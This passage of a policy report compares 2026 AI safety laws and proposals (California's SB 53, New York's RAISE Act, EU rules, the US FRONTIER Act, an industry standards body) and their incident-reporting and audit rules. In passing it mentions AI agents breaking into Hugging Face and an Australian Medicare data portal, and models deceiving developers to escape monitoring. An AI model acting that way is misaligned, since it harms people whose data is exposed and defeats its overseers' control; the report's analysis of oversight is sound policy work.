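| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
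| Who has the most duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | The safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar documents | A summary of the training data |
| What only officials see | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of serious incidents | Technical documents, safety frameworks and incident reports |
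| Outside evaluation | The company must disclose how it uses outside evaluators, but need not use any | Much the same | The code of practice calls for it, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, so the thresholds in the table measure how much computing went into training.

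SB 53 also makes a company's framework partly enforceable. The company must follow what it published, and if it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined for breaching its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a breach.

This uncertainty soon led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Even a clear breach might cost little, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties.

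New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California unless someone is in imminent danger.

EU law imposes broader duties but requires less public disclosure. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, the company must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. It can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, but do not always have to publish them in full.

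The code calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators. The second exception could matter a lot, because few people have the necessary skills.

Developers of open-source models have lighter duties in the EU. They do not have to prepare the technical documents for regulators and business customers if they publish the model's weights and basic information about it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

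The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under rules it drafted in March 2026, its evaluators could demand the weights and the same access as the company's employees, and could make the company switch off any logging that might reveal what they were testing (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The power over logging would help with part of the mutual privacy problem, because a company that secretly recorded the evaluators' questions would be defying a regulator.

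Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these powers but found the rules on independence weak. The rules covered ties to AI companies over the previous 12 months, compared with three years at the EU's medicines agency, and did not require evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. Uuk nevertheless proposed letting people move straight from AI companies to evaluation work until August 2028, because experts are scarce.

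The draft did not require the Commission to publish its findings. European officials could therefore learn more about a model than METR did at OpenAI, and the public might hear nothing. Uuk recommended publishing a redacted summary of each evaluation and letting independent researchers submit evidence.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's definition

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly.

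A developer must report loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if either caused death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these harms.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has the best evidence on both points and initially decides whether to report.

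The definition therefore leaves out most near misses. Hugging Face found the break-in itself, but another victim might not have noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

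A wider definition would have brought officials into the Hugging Face case earlier, but it would not necessarily have informed the public. California keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries.

### Confidential review by the US government

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the US government gets access to frontier models before their wider release. The government shared the framework with the largest AI companies but not with the public.

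On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework (ARI, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the organisations came from both the left and the right. They included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger consumer protection.

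The signatories accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts of the framework. But they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, because the government could use the process to deny or restrict public access to a model. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to read it before writing AI laws.

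In May, while the order was still under discussion, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies under review should not help design the process. Officials were then considering a review that would not necessarily block a release.

The signatories feared that the government might have too much power over releases, while Hatheway feared it might have too little. Outsiders can't tell which concern is justified without reading the framework. Some test results and methods of attack should stay secret, but disclosing whether the government can delay a release wouldn't help a criminal or a foreign spy.

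### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace much of this voluntary arrangement with legal duties. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and divide them into three groups by size.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the government about critical incidents within 72 hours |
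| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a government-licensed organisation for continuous assessment |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. The licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough and would cover models the company used only internally, reporting at least every six months. Both kinds of reviewer could see unredacted records, use the company's systems and speak to staff, as far as their work reasonably required.

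Suppose a licensed organisation finds on 1 March that a company's monitoring misses some of its AI agents. The organisation sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings first. The company has until 15 March to say what it will do. The organisation then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the government its response and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

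The public copy would have to describe each redaction and give a reason for it, so companies could not leave unmarked gaps like those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. State or federal officials could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they considered too broad. Journalists could not request a review, and the bill would prevent them from obtaining the full assessment through a freedom of information request.

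The company would still choose its reviewers. For the yearly audit, the company and its auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The bill would leave the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed organisations to the Commerce Department. These organisations would also have a reason to be strict, because if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, the department would have to revoke their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. These rules are better than a fee with no conditions, but a company could still look for the most lenient licensed organisation.

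The bill would only partly answer Alfour's complaint that companies can ignore outside findings. The company would have to say how it planned to respond to the recommendations, but it would not have to follow them unless later regulations required it. The strongest power would apply to imminent catastrophic risks, which the licensed organisation would have to refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

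The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were large enough. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, although it does not define the phrase. But the report would have been confidential. Congress and the President would receive only anonymous, combined information about such incidents once a year, starting by January 2028.

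The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. But if the federal government enforced the law badly, states could do little to fill the gap.

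LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted in August to add rules on containing models during tests because of the Hugging Face attack. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September.

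### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also in talks in September about a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines those who break the rules.

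| | FRONTIER Act | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The company, which must choose a licensed organisation if it is very large | Probably the body, though the companies might control it |
| What the reviewers see | Models, unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as they need them | Models before release, with access to other material undecided |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Undecided |
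| What happens if a model is unsafe | The government can suspend it if the danger is catastrophic and imminent | Undecided |

A standards body could start work sooner than a new law could pass, and it might find it easier to hire people who know how to test the latest models. But FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, depends on the law for much of its power. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body after a bad result, and members might go easy on one another to keep the group together.

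Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. They would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and to learn one another's secrets, so a neutral party would need to check any conclusions.

The two proposals could work together, with the industry body developing tests, licensed organisations applying them, and the government dealing with companies that failed them. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act while discussing the standards body, so it evidently did not see them as alternatives.

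### Paperwork and the burden on small developers

Legal duties can encourage companies to produce documents instead of making their models safer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, she wanted measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failed tests, a duty to fix faults and clear rules about who is responsible for what.

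A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework can also make the framework less precise. The company's lawyers may replace a promise to test every model for 20 days, for example, with a promise to test "as appropriate". The same problem came up for model cards in the flaw-finding exercise with OLMo.

The FRONTIER Act has a partial solution. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Licensed organisations would then judge whether a very large company's precautions were adequate, so a framework that was complete but ineffective should fail. This would depend on officials understanding the technology well enough to write good requirements, since otherwise the rules could be detailed but outdated.

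Another objection is that a company with thousands of employees can bear these costs more easily than a small one. The bill's sponsors reply that duties would increase with a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Scott Franklin: "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

The computing threshold would exempt most small developers entirely. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

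*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

For a model the size of Marin's, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens, this gives:

*6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴*

That is about 1% of the American threshold and 12% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for projects like Marin. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold but had little revenue would only have to publish reports on its models and report critical incidents.

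The threshold could also exempt dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today may take far fewer in a few years. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a model below the threshold that was as dangerous as today's large ones.
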